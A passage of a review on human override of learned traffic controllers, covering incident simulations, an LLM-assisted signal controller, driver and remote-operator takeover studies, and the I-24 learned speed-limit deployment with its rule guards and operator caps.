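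This is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of the hierarchy. FMA2C agents also get their neighbours' readings, use a different learning algorithm and train for much longer. Longer training can't be the whole explanation, because IPPO trained for just as long and did badly. FMA2C also had less performance to lose on the grid, where its normal travel time of 216 seconds was already longer than with fixed timings. Fixed-time control was the most robust by the same standard, with a rise of only 5%.

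FMA2C needed 1,400 one-hour episodes of training, or 58 days of simulated traffic, against about 4 days for IDQN and MPLight. At two incidents an hour, that training included 2,800 crashes, which in practice only a simulator can supply. The advantage didn't carry over reliably to frozen agents. In the Cologne region, FMA2C agents trained on normal traffic took 292 seconds in incidents, more than twice as long as max-pressure control.

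### A full closure, and what the controller can see

*Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, added a fifth learned policy, CoSLight, and a new controller, GNN-MPC. GNN-MPC learns to predict how queues respond to the signals, instead of learning which phase to pick. Every 10 seconds it compares possible phase sequences across the network and carries out the first step of the best one it finds. The table gives average travel times in seconds on the grid for one mild scenario and for the most severe, in which a road stays fully closed until the simulation ends.

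| Controller | Mild incidents | Full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 292 | 349 |
| Max-pressure | 162 | 282 |
| IDQN | 152 | 573 |
| IPPO | 160 | 341 |
| MPLight | 161 | 233 |
| FMA2C | 214 | 277 |
| CoSLight | 190 | 265 |
| GNN-MPC | 139 | 208 |

IDQN is the second-best controller in the mild scenario and by far the worst in the full closure. It may do badly in the closure because it receives data only from the lanes leading into its junction, whereas the pressure in MPLight falls when an exit fills up.

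These numbers contain the best case for an override anywhere in the simulations. In the full closure, the routine fixed-time plan beat IDQN by 224 seconds, so someone who had switched to it at the start would have helped, with no special skill. In each of the other four scenarios, the same switch would have made journeys longer, and in the mild one it would have nearly doubled them. The value of the override therefore depends on recognising the full closure. Nor does it need a person, since software could switch to max-pressure control, which did better still. (A switch after long queues had formed might gain less. Nobody tested one.)

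Again, training with incidents had no consistent effect. The researchers trained each learned policy with and without incidents and reported whichever version did better in the tests. The version trained with incidents did better for one of the five policies on the grid and for four of the five on the Ingolstadt network.

The Ingolstadt results also bear on what an operator might contribute. GNN-MPC receives an immediate report of each incident, including its location and the number of blocked lanes, while the other controllers do not. Without the report, its travel time was only 2 seconds longer on the grid and not measurably different in Ingolstadt. Data on queues further back made a much larger difference. Many approaches in Ingolstadt widen into short turning lanes just before the junction, and ordinary detectors miss the cars waiting behind those lanes. Adding a count of these cars cut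 travel time from 310 to 268 seconds under max-pressure control and from 306 to 233 seconds under GNN-MPC.

Telling the software that a crash has happened may add little if it can already measure the queues. An operator usually knows more than the crash report contained, such as when the tow truck will arrive, but the experiment didn't test the value of that knowledge. The experiment also had no incident-free runs in Ingolstadt, so some of the benefit may come from heavy traffic in general rather than from the incidents. On the grid, GNN-MPC needed about 10 seconds to plan each decision, and decisions were due every 10 seconds, but the simulation treated each plan as ready instantly.

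Researchers who train signal controllers specifically to recover from disruption still want human oversight at first. AlphaGalileo's *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption*, a press notice about one such controller, lists validation under real disturbances with human oversight among the conditions for field use.

### A language model in place of the officer

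After a crash, a police officer usually goes to the junction and takes over the signals. In *Virtual Traffic Police*, Wei, Wang and Yang (2026) replace the officer with a large language model that adjusts a few numbers in an existing controller, while the controller continues to pick the phases.

In one version, the existing controller is max-pressure control, which picks the phase

$$p^\star=\arg\max_{p}\sum_{(i,j)\in M_p}c_{ij}\,w_{ij}.$$

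$M_p$ is the set of movements that phase $p$ allows, and $w_{ij}$ is the pressure from lane $i$ to lane $j$. The weight $c_{ij}$ stands for the rate at which cars can get through. Suppose a wreck blocks a lane with a pressure of 20, while an open lane has a pressure of 12. With both weights at 1, the controller gives green to the cars that can't move. A weight of 0 for the blocked lane fixes this. A weight of 0.5 works at first (10 against 12), but fails if the pressure behind the wreck grows to 30 (15 against 12). In one demonstration, the language model chose 0.5 when it had no past cases to consult, and 0 when it did.

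Those past cases come from a database that, in the tests, held six records of crashes and road works. Each record links an incident to its effect on road capacity and then to the right adjustment. The software first looks up similar incidents, then different incidents with similar effects on capacity. The language model uses these records to set the weights.

A second call to a language model checks that the capacity of each affected lane changes in the right direction, that the size of the adjustment fits the severity, and that no other lanes have changed. The output passes only if it meets all three conditions. However, the published algorithm sends the new weights to the controller whether or not the output passes, and stores the verdict for future use. A figure caption suggests that only verified outputs reach the controller, so the paper is unclear on this. A checker of this kind may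 also miss the same errors as the model it checks. Wei and colleagues leave a safety filter with guarantees to future work.

In a simulated crash that blocked one whole approach in heavy traffic, adding the language model cut average delay from 306 to 232 seconds under max-pressure control and from 216 to 185 seconds under predictive control. The predictive controller alone therefore did better than max-pressure control with the language model.

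Two other situations had no matching records in the database. The table shows results in heavy traffic, with DeepSeek-V3 first and ChatGPT-4o second. Both models are now old.

| Situation and controller | No language model | Basic prompt only | Full system, first time | Full system, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance delay, max-pressure | 98 s | 65 / 72 s | 5 / 71 s | 0 / 6 s |
| Ambulance delay, predictive | 50 s | 66 / 47 s | 4 / 28 s | 2 / 5 s |
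| Elderly people who cross in time, max-pressure | 30% | 4% / 16% | 84% / 98% | 99% / 99% |
| Elderly people who cross in time, predictive | 19% | 23% / 28% | 40% / 86% | 83% / 97% |

The full system did well in every row on its second attempt, after storing feedback from the first. But in a rare event the first attempt matters most, and first-attempt results depended heavily on the model. With only a basic prompt, DeepSeek-V3 cut the share of elderly pedestrians who crossed in time from 30% to 4%, so a poorly designed assistant can be much worse than no assistant.

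Wei and colleagues call sending an officer slow and labour-intensive, but they don't simulate it. Their results show that the language model's adjustments beat an unadjusted controller at a single junction when the incident is described correctly, but not that they beat an officer, who could also wave cars around the wreck. The method would also need changes before it could guide a learned agent, because a neural network has no labelled weight for each lane to set to zero.

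### Surges in traffic and in ride requests

Surges are easier to prepare for than crashes, because designers can write down many demand patterns in advance and train agents on the worst. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* did this for the nine-junction Athens grid. The researchers estimated which mixtures of demand would most worsen the trained agents' performance, then trained them further on those mixtures. Compared with the same agents before the extra training, queues were shorter in all eight test scenarios and on a network the agents had never seen, by up to 51%. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) builds the search for difficult demand into training.

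*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports that learned control had 11 to 32% less delay than conventional signals using optimised actuated control at one junction under varying demand. *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (2026) turns learned policies into programs, which engineers can inspect more easily than neural networks. In 420 tests with either a 50% surge in demand or a closed approach, the programs had shorter travel times than the original policies in 223, and the average gain was about 1%. An operator could therefore use a readable controller without losing performance, although the tests don't show how well either version handles surges or closures in absolute terms.

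For vehicle fleets, a surge means too many ride requests in one place, and the decision is where to send empty vehicles beforehand. *Robust Vehicle Rebalancing with Deep Uncertainty in Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (2025) uses a neural network to forecast a range of demand for each area, then plans for the whole range instead of a single number. The planner is an optimisation program rather than a team of learned agents. *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a similar problem with electric vehicles.

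In an invented example, a concert is about to end and the forecast is 40 ride requests, with a range of 20 to 90. The fleet gets a penalty of 1 for each unneeded car it sends and 3 for each passenger left waiting. If it plans only for the forecast of 40, it sends 40 cars, and its penalty is 3 × 50 = 150 if 90 people want rides. If it plans for the whole range, it can keep the worst-case penalty as low as possible by sending 73 cars. The penalty is then 53 if only 20 people want rides and 51 if 90 do.

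The 2025 study compares its method with other optimisation models and not with a human dispatcher, so it can't show whether the method or a dispatcher handles a surge better. In the example, a dispatcher would be most useful if she knew something that was missing from the forecast, such as that the concert had been cancelled. She could then correct the forecast and leave the software to move the cars.

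## Experiments with people at the controls

The crash simulations had no human operators, but other researchers have measured what people do at the controls in a signal-timing game, at real junctions and in cars that ask the driver to take over. People timed signals very well when they could see all the traffic and had watched it from the start. They did worse when their controls were crude or when they had to take over suddenly.

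### A traffic signal game

Box (2014), in *Supervised learning from human performance at the computationally hard problem*, turned a traffic simulator into a computer game. The player watches an animated view of the roads from above. After every 10 seconds of simulated traffic, the game pauses and the player chooses the next phase for each junction. One player produced all the human results. Box compared this player's scores with those of 846 visitors to a science exhibition and found that the player was good but not exceptional.

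Box used a T-junction and a small network with three sets of signals. MOVA, a system for single junctions, ran the T-junction, and SCOOT, which coordinates small groups of junctions, ran the network. Cities use both systems widely, and both rely on metal-detecting loops under the road surface. Another controller used temporal-difference (TD) learning, a form of reinforcement learning, with a separate neural network for each junction, which made it close to a small MARL system on the three-junction network. Box also trained neural networks to imitate the player's choices. The table gives average delay per vehicle in seconds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

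| Controller | Information | T-junction | Three junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOVA or SCOOT | Loops | 24.0 (48.7) | 49.8 (37.8) |
| Imitator | Loops | 21.5 (36.0) | 33.3 (29.7) |
| TD learner | Vehicle positions and speeds | 23.2 (40.1) | 27.2 (20.3) |
| Imitator | Vehicle positions and speeds | 18.3 (32.3) | 25.4 (19.4) |
| Human player | Animated view | 16.7 (21.5) | 25.4 (18.1) |

On the three-junction network, vehicles were delayed about half as long under the player as under SCOOT. The player's lead over the TD learner was 28% at the T-junction but only 7% on the network. Delays also varied least under the player, so fewer drivers had a very long wait.

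Part of this lead came from better information, since the animation shows every car. Even with loop data alone, however, the imitator had a third less delay than SCOOT, which Box attributes to the player's strategy. With data on positions and speeds, it matched the player on the three-junction network. It learned from 45 minutes of play, or 1,080 decisions per junction, while the TD learner needed 280,800. Software can evidently copy much of a person's skill at timing signals, which weakens the case for keeping that person at the controls on an ordinary day. But Box warns that there is no guarantee of how the imitator will behave in conditions it never trained on.

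The game was easier than an operator's job. It paused for every decision, so the player could think without penalty, and the player rested for at least half an hour after each 7.5 minutes of play. But the player could change the lights only when prompted, while MOVA and SCOOT could change them at any second. Players also sometimes pressed the wrong key.

Controllers differed most in the heaviest traffic, which suggests a person could be useful in a surge. But the tests varied only the volume of traffic, so the player never had to deal with a blocked exit lane.

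A small test with real cars also favoured the human. Thirty volunteers drove around a figure-of-eight track while a novice, standing 5 m above the road, switched the lights at the crossing. Average delay was 30% lower than with fixed timings. The test lasted 15 minutes, and Box points out that it didn't include the traffic-responsive systems that modern junctions use.

### Police at the junction

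For *Manual Traffic Control for Planned Special Events and Emergencies*, Parr and Wolshon (2015) recorded more than 320 hours of traffic around stadium events in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and Miami Gardens, Florida. Police officers ran the signals at four junctions for 26 hours and 27 minutes of that time. They used a "clicker", which moves the signals to the next phase but cannot skip a phase.

Parr and Wolshon used the video to build a statistical model of the probability, each second, that an officer ends a green, based on which phase is green, how long it has lasted and the gaps between arriving vehicles. Officers held the green for the busiest road while cars kept coming and tried to avoid long gaps, which made their cycles very long. In one Baton Rouge session, the green for the busiest road averaged 295 seconds, and drivers on the other approaches sat through a cycle of more than seven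 and a half minutes.

The researchers then put the model in charge of simulated signals and compared it with actuated control under the same traffic. The table shows six of the nine sessions.

| Junction and date | Vehicles per hour | Average delay, simulated officer | Average delay, actuated signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholson and Roosevelt, 3 November 2012 | 1,033 | 33.7 s | 7.7 s |
| Nicholson and Lee, 3 November 2012 | 1,546 | 61.2 s | 18.2 s |
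| Nicholson and Roosevelt, 17 November 2012 | 1,983 | 44.7 s | 19.4 s |
| Stanford and Perkins, 10 November 2012 | 2,622 | 97.6 s | 72.3 s |
| Stanford and Perkins, 17 November 2012 | 3,197 | 122.6 s | 80.9 s |
| Miami Gardens, 7 January 2013 | 3,460 | 58.0 s | 56.9 s |

Actuated signals had less delay in all nine sessions, although the difference in Miami Gardens could easily be due to chance. Their advantage was smallest at the busiest junctions. In Miami Gardens, the simulated officer caused fewer stops per vehicle, 1.5 compared with 2.2.

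Parr and Wolshon give two likely reasons for the officers' poor results. Cars cross the stop line less densely late in a long green, so each extra second lets fewer through. The clicker also forces officers to give some green to approaches where nobody is waiting, while actuated signals skip them. The comparison is therefore partly a test of the clicker, and a better device might change the result. The researchers suggest a mobile app that would show queues and waiting times and recommend the next phase, but leave the decision to the officer.

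The simulated officer may also be a poor substitute for a real one. When the researchers applied a model of Baton Rouge officers to the Miami Gardens junction, the model's cycles averaged 438 seconds, compared with 194 for the real officers there. This casts doubt on their conclusion that an officer from one city would be just as effective in the other. A model based on phases, times and gaps would miss much of what an officer might react to, such as a crowd of pedestrians or congestion beyond the junction.

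None of the footage shows an emergency. Parr and Wolshon assume that officers direct traffic in much the same way in emergencies as at other times, because police training for the two is similar, but didn't test this. Officers in the footage sometimes extended a green or cut short a red for emergency vehicles, but there were too few cases to analyse.

Police did better in the older field trials that Parr and Wolshon review. At two overloaded junctions in Israel, officers cut the time lost between greens by as much as 60% and raised capacity by up to 9% compared with actuated signals. In Bangkok, police and fixed timings controlled one overloaded junction on alternate days, and there was less delay and queues were shorter under the police. But at four linked junctions in the city, coordinated fixed timings cut travel time by 21% compared with police control, though police still had to step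 in when a major incident reduced road capacity. These trials covered only a few junctions for a few days each, so none of the percentages is very reliable.

Box describes a two-week comparison in Bangkok, by some of the same researchers, in which the police did better than automatic signals in nearly every scenario. The city kept the automatic signals anyway, partly because they freed officers for other work.

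Police seem to do best at a single overloaded junction and worst at coordinating several. Coordination is one of the main reasons to use MARL, so an officer who takes over one junction from a group of trained agents may make coordination worse. Manual control looks more promising just upstream of a bottleneck, such as one created by a crash on an exit lane. Even there, the officer's plan has to cause less delay per minute than the agent's. Otherwise, under the break-even rule, no crash lasts long enough to justify a handover.

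Planners also have to find enough officers. *Selection and allocation of manual traffic control points and personnel during emergencies* (Parr, Wolshon and colleagues, 2015) found that junctions on evacuation routes, near interchanges or on roads with reversed lanes may need two or more officers each. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets planners assume that officers generally run junctions more efficiently than signals do. The simulations of ordinary event traffic contradict that assumption, at least for officers with clickers.

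### Operators who watch screens

Unlike an officer at a junction, who is already looking at the traffic, an operator who watches many screens first has to notice a problem and then judge whether she needs to intervene. Bogg and Birrell studied that judgement in remote operators in *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, extending research on how many automated vehicles one person can monitor.

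The display showed operators how likely each vehicle was to need help. When a vehicle stopped, a timer started, and a visual alert appeared after 10 seconds. The alert reduced the number of unnecessary interventions. One plausible explanation is that a vehicle waiting at a red light looks the same as a stuck one for the first few seconds, and operators are more willing to wait if they know an alert will come.

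Unnecessary overrides are a problem for traffic signals too, because each one disturbs the neighbouring junctions. But a signal agent's poor choice is harder to detect than a stationary vehicle. A signal operator might need a different alert, such as one triggered when a queue has not moved during several green phases.

Operators can also make the opposite error, leaving the automation alone when it is wrong. Since a low number of overrides, as with the Dutch lane signs, can't reveal this error, experimenters can plant faults in the automation and count how many the operators catch. The faults should be rare, because an operator who finds one every ten minutes will keep looking for the next.

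Research on drivers does not clearly show that supervising automation bores people until they stop paying attention. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partial automation as mixed. Some studies found that it left drivers with a poor level of mental workload, and others did not. A traffic operator also has other jobs, such as checking crash reports, so she could miss an agent's mistake because she is too busy rather than bored.

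### How quickly drivers respond

Researchers have studied handovers far more thoroughly in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from a request or critical event to the driver's first intervention, such as braking, steering or pressing a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 76 m in that time.

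The averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The next table shows how much the average changed when researchers varied one condition and kept the others the same.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the limit | +1.35 s |
| A device in the driver's hand | +1.33 s |
| A visual task, with nothing in the hand | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
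| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |

Drivers took longer to respond when they were given more time, so these averages don't measure the fastest that people can respond. With time to spare, a driver may check the mirrors or adjust her seat before she takes the wheel. In a handful of studies, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to an audible request than to a purely visual one.

A further analysis estimates how the conditions combine. In its baseline case, a driver is looking at a screen, has nothing in her hands and hears an urgent request, with no other road users to consider. She takes 2.15 seconds. A device in her hand multiplies this by $e^{0.231}$, or 1.26, and nearby traffic that she has to take into account multiplies it by $e^{0.182}$, or 1.20. With both, the estimate is

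$$2.15\times1.26\times1.20=3.25\text{ seconds}.$$

Average response times are a poor guide to safety because crashes depend on the slowest responses. Zhang and colleagues found that response times varied more in conditions with longer averages. The averages also leave out people who never responded. Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, where a slow response can't hurt anyone, so participants may have felt less need to hurry.

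In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four vehicle manufacturers. This is less than half the average from the experiments. If the manufacturers' drivers were professionals who expected trouble, their average is a poor guide to how quickly a commuter reading her email would take over.

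Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no fixed warning time suits all drivers. Takeover times have a long tail, so a warning based on the average leaves a substantial minority too little time. But drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it. The researchers propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. This would require reliable predictions for the slow minority, whose times are presumably the hardest to predict.

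### From first response to real control

*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* splits a takeover into two stages. Across 540 takeovers, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button, then another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the vehicle. At 100 km/h, a vehicle travels about 195 m in those 7 seconds. The second stage varied much more than the first. Nobody took longer than 5.55 seconds to press the button, but one driver needed another 21.2 seconds to regain control.

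Drivers can take even longer to become aware of their surroundings. After a very distracting drive, most switched off the automation within about 8 seconds but took 12 to 15 seconds to look at the mirror and speedometer. For a few seconds, then, the driver has full control of the car but only a partial idea of what is around it.

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. Other researchers whose work it reviews found situations where drivers had almost no chance of stabilising the car, and recommended that the car then stop itself without asking the driver to take over. The software would keep control because the situation is too urgent for a handover, although urgency is also the usual argument for human intervention.

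Tests of real vehicles show how little time a driver may get. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports that one car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and another 0.47 seconds before. Even the shortest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' data, 0.69 seconds, would have been too slow. A driver who was already watching the road could have stepped in earlier, but one who relied on the request had priority over the software without enough time to use it.

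### Remote staff who join a scene late

A remote operator may at first know even less about the situation than a driver who looks up from a phone, because she may have been watching a different vehicle. This is likely for financial reasons. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), an expert says that remote driving is profitable only if operators do other work while they wait, such as monitoring the fleet. When a vehicle requests help, the operator has to assess the situation before she sends any commands.

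Better displays can shorten this step. In *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) showed people 360-degree driving videos in a headset or on a screen. Those who wore the headset responded faster and more accurately in a choice task. Video delay is another problem, since the operator reacts to a scene that has already changed. *Operating in the Unknown* (2025) tested remote driving with such delays in a simulator. Participants' performance was "good enough", but the researchers still called for studies in real-world conditions.

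Remote assistance makes video delay less dangerous because the software still handles the moment-to-moment driving. The 23 participants in *Introducing ROADS* tried three forms of remote assistance at road works (path planning, trajectory guidance and waypoint guidance), with up to four vehicles requesting help at once. However, if the operator misreads the scene, the vehicle may correctly carry out a bad instruction. Remote staff have already given a robotaxi a wrong answer about a school bus.

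Laboratory tasks probably understate how often this happens. A participant knows that a request is coming and that the researchers will measure her response, and she isn't thinking about any other vehicle. In a harder test, researchers would interrupt her during real monitoring work, show her a scene that began 20 seconds earlier, and include some cases where the vehicle's description of the problem is wrong. They should record wrong answers as well as response times, since an operator can answer faster by looking less carefully.

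### Practice and rare events

The best argument for human priority is that people can act on information the software doesn't have. Box's player used an overhead view that no loop detector provides, and the Bangkok police were still necessary when an incident reduced the road's capacity. An operator who can see a wreck in the exit lane knows the lane is blocked without needing thousands of training examples.

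But people also need practice. In Zhang and colleagues' data, drivers responded a second faster the second time they took over, often within the same session. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the published averages include people who had practised a few minutes earlier. Someone who takes over for the first time in a year will probably be slower than the average of 2.72 seconds.

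This is only indirect evidence that skills fade. People may improve within one afternoon because they are learning what the experiment involves, and their improvement doesn't show how much skill a driver or signal operator loses over years of automation. To measure that loss, researchers would have to follow the same people for a long time, or compare operators who rarely intervene with others who still do so every week.

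Boredom and surprise are also hard to reproduce in experiments. Almost any volunteer in a takeover experiment can guess that something is going to happen. Zhang and colleagues couldn't include drowsiness or the length of the automated drive in their main analysis, because many of the studies lacked data on them. A few studies suggest that the effects are large. Drivers who had their eyes closed before the takeover request took 1.19 seconds longer to respond than alert ones, and drivers who could anticipate a request responded about half a second faster.

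These problems get worse as agents improve. An agent that handles nine out of ten of today's difficult cases leaves the operator with a tenth of the practice, and the remaining cases are probably the hardest. A road authority that wants to keep a human override could replace the lost practice with regular drills. A game like Box's would be a cheap way to run them if it included crashes, didn't pause for decisions, and sometimes put the operator into a situation that had already gone wrong.

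## Field records of learned speed limits and traffic signals

Since 8 March 2024, control-room staff who watch Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, have shared the job with 67 learned agents. Unlike volunteers in takeover experiments, these staff face real surprises. Each agent sets the speed limit on one gantry, a frame above the motorway that carries electronic signs, and the gantries cover 17 miles of road in both directions. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first field deployment of its kind. The agents made 34 million decisions in their first six months. By the end of the first year the total was 70 million, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*.

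The I-24 records show in detail how the designers divided control among agents, fixed rules and people, but they contain much less about how well people use the control they have.

### How a speed limit reaches the sign

All 67 agents use the same policy, which was trained in a simulator. Every 30 seconds, each agent chooses a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. It uses the traffic speed and occupancy (the share of time that vehicles cover the sensor) at its own sensor, the same two readings for the next agent upstream, and the limit that the next agent downstream has just chosen. The agents choose in order, starting with the one furthest downstream, because each needs its downstream neighbour's choice.

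That makes 8,040 decisions an hour, far too many for anyone to approve. Instead, engineers wrote the road authority's requirements into a chain of rules that takes priority over the policy:

1. Action masking removes some options before the policy chooses. Under the US manual on traffic signs, limits that warn of slowing traffic may drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next. An agent therefore cannot pick a limit more than 10 mph above the next sign downstream.
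2. Speed matching moves some choices of 30 or 70 closer to the actual speed of traffic.
3. A maximum limit caps each sign. Most signs allow 70 mph, but some allow only 65 or 55, and operators can set their own maximum for events such as roadworks.
4. Bounce correction finds any single sign that shows a higher limit than the signs on both sides of it, and lowers it.
5. SmartWay CS, the control-room software, checks the limits against the constraints and posts them.

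Everything after the masking can replace a limit that the policy has already picked. When the policy picks 30, speed matching replaces it with

$$V=\min\big(a_{\text{down}}+10,\;f(v)\big),$$

where $a_{\text{down}}$ is the limit on the next sign downstream, $v$ is the traffic speed and $f$ rounds up to the next multiple of 10. The software also keeps the result between 30 and 70.

Suppose the policy picks 30 while traffic moves at 43 mph, and the next sign downstream shows 30. Rounding 43 up gives 50, but the step rule allows at most 40, so the sign posts 40. The next agent upstream then receives 40 as its neighbour's choice and can pick 30, 40 or 50. If it picks 50 and the agent upstream of it picks 60, drivers approaching the queue pass signs for 60, 50, 40 and 30.

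The control centre asked for speed matching so that staff could easily explain the limits to motorists. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, acknowledge that this prevents "more exotic" ways to break up waves of stop-and-go traffic. An agent might learn to slow drivers well before they reach a wave, giving the wave time to dissolve. People decided before the system went live that an understandable limit mattered more than any such gain.

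Some of these rules involve small choices that are easy to overlook. If three signs in a row would show 30, 60 and 50, the 60 breaks the rule on bounces. The 2024 paper replaces it with the lower of its neighbours, 30, while the 2025 paper uses the higher, 50. Both satisfy the rule, but the 2024 method keeps drivers at 30 for another half mile.

The guards also miss some bad choices. Speed matching changes a choice of 30 mph, and a choice of 70 if occupancy is high, but never a choice of 40, 50 or 60. If traffic is moving at 25 mph and an agent picks 60, speed matching does not change it. The designers expected errors mainly at the two ends of the scale.

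### What an operator can change

The only direct control over the speed signs that Zhang and colleagues describe for operators is a maximum limit. The software posts the agent's limit or the maximum, whichever is lower, so operators can use the maximum only to lower a posted speed. An operator who thinks 70 is too fast can cap the sign at 50, but the cap doesn't help if she thinks a 30 is a false alarm. This seems a sensible restriction on operators' priority over the agent, since a cap set by mistake slows traffic, while a limit raised by mistake could send drivers into a queue at speed.

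A cap is most useful when the operator knows something that is not in the agents' five numbers. The Tennessee transport department's report on the project, *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025), lists live road-weather data among the functions the system did not yet have. On an icy morning with little traffic, an agent gets much the same readings as on a dry one and will probably pick 70. An operator who has seen the ice on camera could cap the signs at 50.

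The operator's cap can cause a problem at the previous sign, though. The software applies caps only after every agent has chosen, so the agent upstream of a capped sign still receives the uncapped 70. If that agent also picks 70, as it may, drivers would see a limit of 70 followed by 50, which is twice the permitted drop. The check in SmartWay CS should catch this, and the operator can avoid it by capping the earlier sign at 60. This is a mild case of the problem at junction B, where an agent kept acting on what its neighbour would normally do.

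Operators have more say over other equipment on the same road. According to Castro and Barbour, the wider system posts speed limits itself, but a technician must enter lane closures before it works out the lane signs, and it only recommends new timings for traffic signals on nearby roads. After a crash, the agents therefore slow the traffic behind it straight away, but the technician reports which lane has closed, and the signal plan for diverted traffic remains a recommendation. The decisions left to people come up a few times a day and affect other roads, whereas the agents' decision comes up every 30 seconds.

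People also decide which software versions run. Each new version runs on live traffic data for about a month without controlling the signs, then has to pass a checklist of responses while connected to the control-room software. The learned policy ran this way from 1 January 2024 until its launch in March. By December 2024 the team had put 16 releases through the process. People can approve 16 releases but not 34 million separate decisions, and each approval covers every decision until the next release. However, a month of testing may include few serious crashes, or none in bad weather.

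### How often the agents' choices stood

Developers and officials often quote a 98% figure for I-24. This is the share of decisions in which no guard changed the policy's choice, and it applies only to signs with the usual maximum of 70 mph. The table gives the average daily shares over the first six months.

| Signs and hours | Agent's choice stood | Speed matching | Maximum limit | Bounce correction |
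|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signs, westbound | 81.3% | 1.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% |
| All signs, westbound, peak hours | 78.4% | 7.3% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| All signs, eastbound | 87.4% | 2.6% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| All signs, eastbound, peak hours | 84.4% | 12.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 70 mph signs, westbound | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 70 mph signs, westbound, peak hours | 93.0% | 5.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| 70 mph signs, eastbound | 97.6% | 2.1% | 0% | 0.3% |
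| 70 mph signs, eastbound, peak hours | 86.5% | 11.7% | 0% | 1.8% |

Six signs in each direction have a legal maximum below 70, but the policy learned as if every sign allowed 70. Whenever traffic is light, it picks 70 for these signs too, and the cap lowers the speed to the legal maximum. These corrections don't show how well the agents judge traffic, so an assessment of the agents can fairly exclude them. The figures for all signs are the right ones for establishing who determined the number on the sign.

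The peak hours are more informative than either average, because thousands of obvious decisions, such as showing 70 mph on an empty road at three in the morning, push the average up. In the eastbound peak, the guards changed about one decision in seven, even on the 70 mph signs. Most of those changes came from speed matching, so the policy was often choosing an extreme limit that the control centre would not have wanted on the sign.

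All of these shares also overstate the agents' freedom, because they count every masked decision as the agent's own. If the policy would have chosen 60 but took 50 because the mask allowed nothing higher, the table records 50 as an agent's choice that stood.

Vanderbilt University describes the first year as "98% effectiveness, with minimal need for intervention". The 98% figure compares the policy with fixed rules, which treat an operator's cap as one more maximum to enforce. It doesn't measure how often the agents improved traffic or how often operators stepped in. Judging how people and agents share control would require data on how often operators lowered a maximum, for how long, and what the agents had chosen at the time. This data would be easy to collect, because the system already logs its decisions every 30 seconds.

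### Nine minutes ahead of the control room

To measure how fast the agents react to crashes and other unusual events, Zhang and colleagues plotted speeds from the roadside radar for the first half of 2024 and marked all 546 cases of non-recurrent congestion by hand. On average, the agents responded less than a minute after the congestion began. The control room's records of the same events started more than nine minutes after the congestion did.

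The control room's time is measured up to the moment a record appears in its database, and by then someone may have taken a call, found the right camera and worked out what had happened. The agent only has to detect slow traffic. It doesn't identify whether the cause is a crash, a stalled lorry or debris in the road, and it doesn't send help. The difference in time also doesn't show that an operator would have chosen a worse speed limit, since operators were not choosing speed limits.

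The choice of events probably also favours the agents. The researchers identified events from radar data, which the agents also use, so every event had already slowed traffic enough to appear in that data. A car that crashed onto the verge at night without causing a queue would be missing from the list, though a passing driver might well have reported it by phone. However, the control room had no record of 209 of the 546 events.

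Learning accounts for only a small part of the nine minutes. The program that set the limits before the agents took over used hand-written rules, and its average response time in the comparison was 2.15 minutes. So any automatic controller with these sensors would have reacted about seven minutes before the control room's record, and the learned policy added roughly a minute and a half to that lead. The extra time is still useful when cars are approaching a standing queue at 70 mph.

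Some control-room staff noticed the head start and began to use the agents as an alarm. They check nearby cameras for a crash when the speed limits drop at an unusual time or place. This helps with handovers, though nobody designed it for that purpose. In the earlier break-even example, an operator who needs 4 minutes to prepare and hears of a crash after 9 minutes should take over only if the crash will last more than 19 minutes. If she hears after 1 minute, the threshold falls to 11 minutes. Earlier warning from a fast agent can make human intervention worthwhile in more crashes.

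The alarm can miss crashes, so staff would still have to watch the cameras and answer the phone. Limits drop every day in the morning rush, so a crash inside an existing queue may produce nothing unusual on the signs. The alarm also fails when the agent doesn't react to a crash, and an operator who has come to rely on the alarm may then notice the crash later than she used to.

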